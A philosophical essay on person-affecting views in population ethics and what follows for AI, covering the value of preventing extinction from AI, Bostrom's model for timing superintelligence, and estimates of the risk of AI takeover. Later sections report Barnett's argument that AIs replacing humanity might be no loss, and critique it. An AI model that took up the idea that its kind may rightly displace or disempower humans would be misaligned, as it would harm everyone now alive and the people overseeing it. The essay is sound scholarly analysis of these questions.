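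A defender can reply that Tim's case is different because a better salary helps somebody who will exist whichever job she takes, while Tim's extra welfare matters only if he is going to exist. This reply is consistent with the rest of the view, but it concedes Adelstein's point that the incomparability in Tim's case is not the familiar kind. Examples about jobs therefore do little to make that incomparability credible.

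Andreas Mogensen accepts the cancelling effect and uses it to block anti-natalism, as Southan's *Summary* of his paper *Do not go gentle* explains. Suppose that Poppy exists at level 5 whatever we do. Adding Diego and Eva, both at level 1, makes the world neither better nor worse. Adding Diego at −1 and Eva at 5 is better than adding both at 1, because Eva gains much more than Diego loses. So this second addition cannot be worse than adding no one, even though Diego's life is not worth living and, on this view, Eva's life does not make the world better.

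Mogensen makes the same argument about the parts of a single life. David Benatar, the best-known anti-natalist, holds that the bad things in a life count against starting it but the good things do not count in favour. A life with one phase at level 5 and one at −1 is clearly better than a life with both phases at level 1. If the first life were worse than never existing, the second would be too, although it contains nothing bad. But Benatar denies that a purely good life is worse than never existing.

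Mogensen therefore answers the charge of anti-natalism, but only by accepting the other charge. If Eva's happiness can cancel the badness of Diego's life, then Janice's existence can cancel the goodness of Jane's gain. John Broome, who named this effect "greedy neutrality", found it so implausible that he gave up the asymmetry. Adelstein adds that creating many happy people in a world of miserable ones would make that world incomparable with a neutral world, rather than bad.

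Roberts avoids anti-natalism without greedy neutrality. In McMahan's example, we can populate a distant planet with a great many people who will have good lives and a smaller number who will have bad ones. McMahan argues that the asymmetry would forbid this. Roberts thinks we may do it, because before we act, each possible settler, considered separately, has a much better chance of a good life than of a bad one, and we may take similar gambles for our own children. She nevertheless concludes that the populated world is worse than the empty one, because it contains miserable people. Her answer depends on our not knowing who will be miserable. If we knew that a particular settler was bound to suffer, we couldn't justify creating him as a good gamble for him.

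### Giving up a single ranking

St. Jules again rejects a fixed ranking of outcomes, as he did when discussing the sequence argument. In a comment on the essay, he says that the most plausible person-affecting views "let go of axiology as normally conceived". Replying to Thornley, he recommends a two-step method from the economist Partha Dasgupta. We first reject any option that is worse than another option with exactly the same people. We then choose whichever remaining option is best for the people who will exist in any case.

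In Adelstein's example, A eliminates B. Bob and Jane do equally well in A and C, so we may choose either. If A is unavailable, we choose B over C for Jane's sake, and her gain counts in full. This answers the objection about cancelled gains better than incomparability does. But on St. Jules's view, whether B is better than C now depends on what other options are available. Thornley finds this unconvincing as an account of which outcome is better, but more plausible as an account of what we may do, which he addresses with a separate argument.

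St. Jules has his own reasons for not wanting a single ranking. In his series *Radical empathy*, he argues that we should be guided by what individuals would care about. People with miserable lives would care about not having them. If we never create a happy person, she never has any concerns for us to neglect. This explains the asymmetry without the premises behind the furnace example. But it gives no weight to the idea, central to Adelstein's essay, that a good life is worth creating for what it contains.

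### Narrow views and the third option

Adelstein's argument about what we may do is a dilemma from Thornley, who argues that both narrow and wide person-affecting views fail. Suppose we can create Amy at wellbeing level 1 or Bob at level 100. Narrow views permit creating either, since neither would have a complaint, while wide views require creating Bob.

Against narrow views, he adds the option of creating both Amy and Bob at level 10. It now seems wrong to create Amy alone at 1, because she could have had 10 and Bob could have had a good life too. Creating both at 10 also seems wrong, because Bob loses 90 units so that Amy can have a mediocre life. Adelstein supports this by splitting the choice into two steps. Suppose we have already created Bob at 10, and can now either raise him to 100 or create Amy at 10. Anyone who puts existing people before possible ones should help Bob.

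That leaves only Bob at 100. But a narrow view allowed us to create Amy at 1 before the extra option appeared. So adding an option that is wrong to choose has made it wrong to create Amy at 1. Thornley compares this to a joke about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie instead of blueberry, hears that there is also cherry, and says that in that case he will have the blueberry.

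St. Jules replies that the Morgenbesser story is funny because Morgenbesser has no reason to switch, whereas here there is a clear reason. When the only options were Amy at 1 and Bob at 100, Amy could not have been better off. Once another option would give her 10, creating her at 1 leaves her worse off than she could have been. People often revise their choices when they learn new facts about their options, and St. Jules sees nothing suspicious in doing so here.

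He is right that the extra option is relevant, but it is less clear that it gives Amy a strong complaint. If she objects that we could have created her at 10, we can answer that this would have been wrong, because it would have left Bob 90 units worse off. A narrow theorist has to say that Amy can fairly complain about missing a benefit that we should not have given her. That is odd, but less embarrassing than the joke about the pies suggests.

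### Wide views and the two levers

Wide views avoid this problem because they do not allow us to create Amy at 1 instead of Bob at 100. They face a difficulty when the choices are separate. Suppose pulling a left lever creates Amy at 1, and Bob will come into existence at 100 unless we pull a right lever. We decide about Amy first, then about Bob. Each pull is permissible taken alone, because a person-affecting view lets us create Amy and does not require us to create Bob.

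If the two levers are tied together, we must pull both or neither. Pulling both creates Amy at 1, while pulling neither creates Bob at 100, so a wide view forbids pulling. If the view allows us to pull the same levers one after the other, then whether we may pull both depends on whether they are tied together. If it forbids that too, then once we have created Amy we must create Bob, although we could have declined to create him if we hadn't pulled Amy's lever. What we owe Bob then depends on something we may have done decades ago. Thornley shows that every wide view has to accept one of these results.

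The second result has strange consequences for ordinary advice. Before you could advise a friend on whether to have a child, she would have to tell you about every child she had previously had or decided against. If she once declined to have a child with a better life, she must not have this one, however wonderful its life would be.

Adelstein tries to strengthen the point with the case of a friend who long ago declined to create someone, either Chris at 10 or Joe at 1,000, and has forgotten which. If it was Chris, she can now create Frank at 100, and if it was Joe, she can create Frank at 500. Adelstein says the view obliges her to create Frank at 100. This is a mistake, because the view permits her to create nobody in either period. It implies instead that she may create Frank at 100 but must not create him at 500. This result is at least as awkward, since the view forbids the better of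 the two lives.

St. Jules accepts that it matters whether the levers are tied together. When Thornley pressed him on this, he said he did not "find that very objectionable". At the start, any plan that ends with Amy alone is wrong, because a plan that ends with Bob alone is available. Once Amy exists, Bob alone is no longer possible, and we are free not to create him. If we went wrong, it was earlier, when we created Amy without committing ourselves to creating Bob. Thornley also asks why we had to make that commitment. It would not help Amy, and if it would be good for Bob, we seem to have a reason to create him in the ordinary case too. St. Jules answers that the commitment leads to an outcome that is better for people in general, whoever they turn out to be. A wide theorist can say this, but it moves away from the idea that morality is about effects on particular people.

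Lukas Gloor gives a more relaxed answer in *Population ethics without axiology*, where he argues that ethics is about interests and goals and that nothing has value apart from them. A choice that affects who will exist also affects which interests will exist, so he doesn't expect a single answer about what is best for everybody. He thinks someone can reasonably focus on helping existing people, as long as they follow a minimal rule about the rest, which he puts as "don't be a jerk".

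In his comments on Thornley's post, Gloor says that creating only Amy breaks this rule when creating Bob would have been just as easy. People who did not know whether they would be Amy or Bob might ask us to create both, neither or only Bob, but never only Amy at level 1. The effort required also matters, so a 20-year-old who wants a child need not wait 15 years for a technology that would make the child happier. Having another child later would be a new decision.

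This is close to how people ordinarily think about having children, and it makes the dependence on circumstances seem less arbitrary. But Gloor's rule partly depends on how much thought the chooser gave to possible people, and Thornley doubts that intentions affect whether an act is permissible, as opposed to whether we should blame somebody for it. Gloor also counts the total view among the defensible options, so he can't say that Adelstein is making a mistake, only that a person-affecting theorist need not be.

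### Reasons that permit

Pummer also declines to rank outcomes, but his distinction between requiring and permitting reasons gives stricter rules about what we may do. Any suffering in a possible life gives us a requiring reason not to create that life, even if it would be good overall. The view does not lead to anti-natalism, because 60 years of happiness is enough to make it permissible to create a person who will also suffer for six months. Pummer thinks billions of happy lives could similarly make it permissible to create one miserable person as a side effect, even if we know who that person will be.

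Permitting reasons depend on the alternatives. Suppose we could instead create Bob with 60 years of happiness and no suffering. Amy's six months of suffering still count against creating her, and she would be no happier than Bob, so we have no permitting reason to choose her over him. This explains why, in many realistic cases, it is wrong to create the worse-off person. It does not cover a choice between 40 and 60 years of happiness when neither life contains any suffering. Pummer accepts that we may then create the person with 40. He suspects that our intuitions go wrong because we can't really imagine a life without even mild boredom or frustration.

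Pummer directly answers the charge that an extra person cancels a benefit to somebody who already exists. If pressing a button would save Fred from a broken toe and also create Amy, who would have 60 good years, Pummer says we must press it. On his view, her happiness "silences" the reason against creating her, so the reason to help Fred decides what we should do. Adelstein wanted this verdict, but Pummer needs an extra principle to reach it, and he leaves open exactly how silencing works.

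Thornley's third option is still a problem if nobody suffers. On Pummer's rule, an option is wrong if any alternative defeats it, even an alternative that is itself defeated. Amy and Bob at 10 defeats Amy at 1, and Bob at 100 defeats Amy and Bob at 10. So a wrong option can make another option wrong, just as a team that loses the final has still eliminated its semi-final opponent. The comparison makes this result easier to accept, but defeats can also form a cycle. Pummer describes three options, each containing two of Amy, Bobby and Carley, with one at 100 and the other at 50. Each option is defeated by another because somebody could have had 100 instead of 50, so the rule makes all three wrong. He suggests several repairs but does not choose between them.

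Adelstein would stress the main drawback of Pummer's view, which is that declining to create happy people would not even be unkind, however many we could create without sacrifice. Adelstein finds it obvious that we would have to create galaxies of grateful people if doing so required no sacrifice, and nobody who shares that conviction will be satisfied with a view that merely permits us to create them.

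### Does the view help with the Repugnant Conclusion?

Some people hold person-affecting views partly to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Adelstein gives three replies. First, other theories avoid it with less serious drawbacks, and he suggests a critical-level view with a low threshold. Second, person-affecting views do not obviously avoid it in a satisfying way, because they seem to make a world of very happy people incomparable with a larger world of barely happy ones. Third, he thinks the conclusion is true, so he does not count avoiding it as an advantage.

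Adelstein's suggestion about critical levels is awkward because he had earlier argued that such views have absurd results, though he claims only that they are less bad. The point about incomparability is stronger, but it applies best when the two worlds contain entirely different people. If a very happy population already exists and would have to sink to a barely good level to make room for the others, defenders of a person-affecting view can say that this is worse for the existing people and that nothing requires them to accept it. Many people have this case in mind when they recoil from the Repugnant Conclusion, and here the view supports their reaction.

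## How much preventing extinction from AI is worth

Adelstein thinks the dispute over person-affecting views matters a lot in practice. In his December 2025 essay, he argues that if creating happy people is good, then avoiding extinction is a key priority, because survival would allow an enormous number of happy people to exist. This is a form of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority now. He says the future could contain about 10^52 people, possibly many more, and that each dollar spent on reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or something comparably bad, raises the expected future population by 10 billion.

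He takes the second figure from the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021). *The case for strong longtermism* does reach 10 billion lives per dollar, but only for work on AI safety and only on the largest of its three estimates of the future population. They assume that AI has at least a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as extinction over the coming century, and that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent at least 1 per cent of those catastrophes. So $1 billion lowers the risk by one in 100,000. With 10^24 expected future beings, that is as valuable as saving 10^19 lives, or 10 billion lives per dollar.

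The table gives their results in lives per $100 for three kinds of work. For comparison, $100 spent on antimalarial bednets saves about 0.025 lives.

| Expected future beings | AI safety | Pandemic preparedness | Asteroid detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1 trillion | 200 million | 300,000 |
| 10^18 | 1 million | 200 | 0.3 |
| 10^14 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.00003 |

AI safety beats bednets in every row, but in the last row the benefit is one life per dollar. The AI estimates are also the least certain. Greaves and MacAskill say that there is no hard quantitative evidence for them, and that their argument depends on how little money the field was receiving when they wrote. If the risk were only 0.001 per cent, and $1 billion removed only 0.001 per cent of it, $100 would save 0.001 lives in the last row, which is worse than bednets. They find that combination of assumptions unreasonable but accept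 that others will disagree.

Adelstein also misdescribes what the dollar buys. The paper equates the benefit with saving 10 billion lives, not with 10 billion more people existing, because an AI takeover might still leave a huge population of AIs, or of people under a bad ruler. His two figures are also inconsistent. On the same assumptions, 10^52 future people would give 10^38 lives per dollar. The largest population the paper estimates is 10^45 lives, for digital minds across the Milky Way, although settling other galaxies would add many more.

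### Survival without the Repugnant Conclusion

The value of preventing extinction depends heavily on whether future lives count. A policy that cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million expected lives if only the 8 billion people now alive count, and 10^50 if 10^52 future lives count too. Even with only 10^14 future lives, it would save a trillion, which is 12,500 times as many as 80 million, so Adelstein's case for making extinction a priority would hold even if his figure were far too high.

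The argument for preventing extinction for the sake of future people does not need the Repugnant Conclusion either, only the claim that good lives add value. Someone who holds a critical-level view, or Nebel's theory with its separate scale for important goods, can agree that a long future full of excellent lives would be far better than an empty one. Variable-value views support a weaker version of the argument, because on these views 10^52 people might be worth little more than a trillion people.

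The Repugnant Conclusion matters when we ask what kind of future to aim for. Suppose humanity could have either a trillion people at welfare level 80 or 100 trillion people at level 1. The totals are 80 trillion and 100 trillion, so the second future is better on the total view. On a critical-level view with a threshold of 10, the first future is worth 70 trillion and the second is worth minus 900 trillion, which makes the second worse than extinction. Supporters of the two theories could therefore work together to prevent extinction and then disagree about which future to pursue.

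People with person-affecting views also have a strong reason to prevent extinction from AI, since it would kill everybody alive. Eighty million expected lives is more than the number of people who die in a year from all causes. On these views, though, the absence of later generations doesn't make the catastrophe worse. Greaves and MacAskill add that AI differs from an asteroid because a large population might exist whether or not AI takes over. In that case, AI safety work can make those lives better without increasing their number, which most population theories count as a benefit. Narrow person-affecting views are an exception, because the two futures would contain different people, so nobody would be worse off in one than in the other.

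### How long to wait

Population ethics matters more to the question of how fast to develop AI. A delay harms people now alive, some of whom will die before AI can help to cure their diseases, while the added safety would benefit everyone who might live afterwards. The case for waiting is therefore weaker if those later people count for less.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk and all future generations count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence is not safe for people alive today.

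In his simplest model, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching superintelligence therefore raises life expectancy whenever the chance of success times 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk of extinction below about 97 per cent. This cutoff depends heavily on the size of the medical benefit. If success gave people only 60 more years, compared with 40 without superintelligence, the cutoff would be 33 per cent.

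Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk of catastrophe. His formula implies that people should wait until that risk falls to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

At that point, another year of safety work gains them no more than they lose by risking death before the launch. If research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 19 per cent. The best delay is then about eight months if the risk starts at 20 per cent, and a little over nine years if it starts at 50 per cent. If research removes only 1 per cent a year, waiting lowers the risk so slowly that people should launch at once at any risk below 69 per cent.

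The total view favours a much longer delay. Suppose that other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, a number invented for this example, and that a delay of a few decades loses almost nothing compared with the whole future. Deaths during the delay then have little effect on the total, because new people replace those who die. With the same 10 per cent rate of progress and a starting risk of 20 per cent, the best delay rises from eight months to about 29 years, by which time the risk is below 1 per cent.

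Bostrom finds that discounting future years usually lengthens the best delay before launch, as does assuming that people value each extra year less than the one before. A better quality of life after launch shortens it, and so does giving priority to the worst off, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He also expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the actual system, and then to slow down as they solve the easier problems. In many of his scenarios the best plan is therefore what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

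He does not recommend a particular policy. A badly designed pause could push development into secret military programmes or become a permanent ban. In the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had also planned to analyse the question for all future generations, but left this out for length.

Some readers there objected to the whole approach. One critic compared the person-affecting stance to that of somebody willing to kill everyone in their path to avoid dying, and said that under it, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a faint hope of immortality. On Bostrom's own numbers, a medieval generation could raise its remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 56 by accepting a 4 per cent chance of living 1,400 years and a 96 per cent chance of human extinction. If humanity then went extinct, none of us would exist, but on this stance that would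 not count against the gamble. The critic added that existing people do care about the future of humanity, and that almost any politician would regard universal infertility as a catastrophe even if everybody alive stayed happy.

Bostrom replied that he does not think the person-affecting stance is correct on its own, but that it may be part of a better and more complicated view. He also said that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than about everyone who might live in the future. That is true of most public spending, but it doesn't answer the example of infertility. People can give future generations much less weight than themselves and still think ending the human race matters. Even a modest weight would matter here because the possible future population is so large.

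### Whether AI successors would count

On the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett disputes the view that total utilitarians should favour a long delay in AI development. An asteroid could destroy civilisation and everything of value that might follow, whereas AIs that replaced humanity could build their own civilisation, with an immense number of minds whose lives might be as good as ours. A utilitarian who gives no special weight to the human species can't assume that such a future is nearly worthless. Barnett suspects that many people who call their case for delay utilitarian are relying on a preference for the survival of humans as a category.

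He then considers how a pause would affect people now alive. If about 68 million people die each year, and advanced AI could have saved them, a ten-year pause would result in 680 million avoidable deaths, equal to about 8.3 per cent of the world's population. If the pause cut the risk of extinction from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, it would do existing people more harm than good. One of his critics accepted that a pause is bad on utilitarian grounds if future lives count for nothing and it reduces the risk by less than about one percentage point a year, but he expected a larger reduction. The figure of 680 million is also an upper limit, because AI could save that many people only if it prevented every death from the first day of the pause.

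Critics also replied that Barnett had given no evidence that an AI civilisation would be comparably valuable. They argued that AIs may not be conscious and may not care about the things that make human lives good, whereas our children share our biology and much of our culture. Barnett answered that developers will train AIs on human data, and that an AI civilisation could turn out better than ours as well as worse.

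He is right that the total view gives no automatic preference to humans, but uncertainty doesn't make the two futures equal. If our best guess is that an AI civilisation would achieve half as much value as a human one, cutting the risk of replacement by one percentage point would preserve the equivalent of 5 × 10^49 lives out of 10^52, and the deaths caused by a pause would be negligible by comparison. If our best guess is that AIs would do better, then by the same arithmetic, it would be better to let them replace us. On the total view, the decision depends almost entirely on what AIs will value and whether they will be conscious, and nobody yet has good evidence on either question.

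### Adelstein's larger worry

The value of preventing extinction from AI also depends heavily on what humans would do with the future if they kept control of it, and Adelstein is not optimistic. In his essay *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* (Bentham's Bulldog 2026), published in July by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he argues that we should expect to lose more value through moral errors than through extinction.

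He first argues that nearly every past society committed atrocities without recognising them as such, and that it would be suspicious if this had stopped only recently. Today tens of billions of farmed animals live in conditions that we would call torture if people endured them. He worries more about wild animals, because most people oppose the suffering of farmed animals but want to leave nature as it is. People might also create vast numbers of digital minds and treat them terribly. Finally, even a kind and prosperous civilisation may have little interest in creating as many happy lives as it can.

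The last of these worries follows from the total view. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100 units, the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, and survivors would achieve only 1 per cent of the best future's value. The expected loss from extinction is then 10 units, and the expected loss from the survivors' failures is 89.1. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would add 0.01 units of expected value, while helping the survivors achieve 2 per cent instead of 1 would add 0.9, which is 90 times as much.

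On the total view, even one per cent could be far too high. If 10^52 happy lives are possible and a flourishing civilisation creates only 10^40 equally happy ones, it achieves a trillionth of the available value.

Bentham's Bulldog says that nearly all the standard theories in population ethics make it good to create well-off people, and that on standard accounts failing to create as many as possible could lose most of the achievable value. The second claim needs the stronger assumption that value keeps rising roughly in proportion to the number of people, as it does on the total view. If the value of extra people levels off, a civilisation of 10^40 people may already have achieved nearly everything. On a person-affecting view, the people it never creates are no loss. The total view also faces the Repugnant Conclusion. If modest lives take far fewer resources to sustain than excellent ones,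 it may favour filling the universe with them, which many people would consider a moral error. Adelstein's fears about cruelty to animals and digital minds are more secure, because they do not depend on whether unconceived happy people matter.

His ranking also depends on how likely extinction is. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he put the chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone at 2.6 per cent. He reached this by multiplying five estimates:

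- a 90 per cent chance that we build superintelligent agents
- a 30 per cent chance that current training methods fail to make them safe
- a 30 per cent chance that better methods fail too
- a 40 per cent chance that no near miss leads us to shut the project down
- an 80 per cent chance that the AI can then succeed

He estimated a further chance of about 8 per cent that other uses of AI would lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment. He called the 2.6 per cent figure optimistic but still thought it dreadful.

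In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Max Harms objects that multiplying stages in this way hides the connections between them and leaves out other routes to disaster. The result is also sensitive to the inputs, and would be about one in three with 80 per cent at every stage. Even so, Adelstein's ranking could hold with a much higher estimate of extinction risk. If survivors would achieve 1 per cent of the possible value, the expected loss from moral errors is greater than that from extinction unless the chance of extinction is about 50 per cent or higher. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think extinction is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence, would therefore reject the ranking.

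A larger loss may be harder to prevent, so it is not always the better one to work on. Bentham's Bulldog recommends research on AI consciousness, better collective decision-making, and building AIs that reflect on morality and are motivated to act on their conclusions. He argues that few people work on these problems and that improving the character of AIs is no harder in principle than aligning them. But he expects people to ignore moral advice that they find strange, and doubts that world leaders would fill the universe with happy digital minds because an AI told them to. If he is right about that, the most valuable part of the future on his theory may be the hardest to secure.

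He can partly answer this by appealing to timing. Powerful AI might let a government or company preserve its values indefinitely, or let a small group seize control. An error made then could last as long as civilisation does, so improving values beforehand could have a permanent effect, while improving them later might have no effect.

### Tiny chances and enormous stakes

All these calculations multiply very large numbers by small probabilities, so they can be compared to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward in return. However unlikely he is to be honest, he can promise enough to make handing it over seem worthwhile in expectation, but most people think you should refuse.

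Thornley, whose dilemma about narrow and wide views Adelstein borrows, argues in his April 2026 post *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that defenders of AI safety can't answer the charge of Pascal's mugging just by saying, as they often do, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is not tiny. He imagines a stranger who says that everyone has a 50 per cent chance of going to hell and offers to prevent it in exchange for your wallet. Even if the danger is that likely, handing over your wallet is very unlikely to prevent it. Thornley concludes that people who work on AI safety have to show that their work is likely enough to avert a catastrophe. He thinks it is, because the outcome is still so undecided. A commenter added that many people's actions can together change the risk substantially, which is not true of handing over a wallet.

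The probability of averting an AI catastrophe looks much smaller for a single donor than for a society. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a society that spends $1 billion has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting one. People already take precautions against smaller risks. For example, they wear helmets on 35-mile bicycle rides, which carry about a one-in-a-million chance of death. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the same one-in-a-million standard. But a donor who gives $10,000 at the same rate lowers the risk by only one in ten billion, and few everyday precautions involve odds that small.

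The expected size of the future depends on a second small probability. A 0.01 per cent chance that humans settle the Milky Way adds 10^32 expected lives, so the largest scenarios dominate any average. Somebody who distrusts such reasoning can leave out space settlement and digital minds and use 10^14 future lives instead. AI safety still comes out well ahead of bednets on the paper's other assumptions, though that result does not use Adelstein's figure of 10^52.

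Greaves and MacAskill regard the objection as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail. They tentatively reject it because the alternative is also hard to accept. The difficulty arises in a series of gambles, each with a slightly lower chance of winning than the one before but a vastly better prize. Anyone who does not prefer the last gamble, a tiny chance of an enormous prize, to the first must either turn down an arbitrarily large improvement in the prize at some step because of an arbitrarily small drop in the odds, or give up transitivity.
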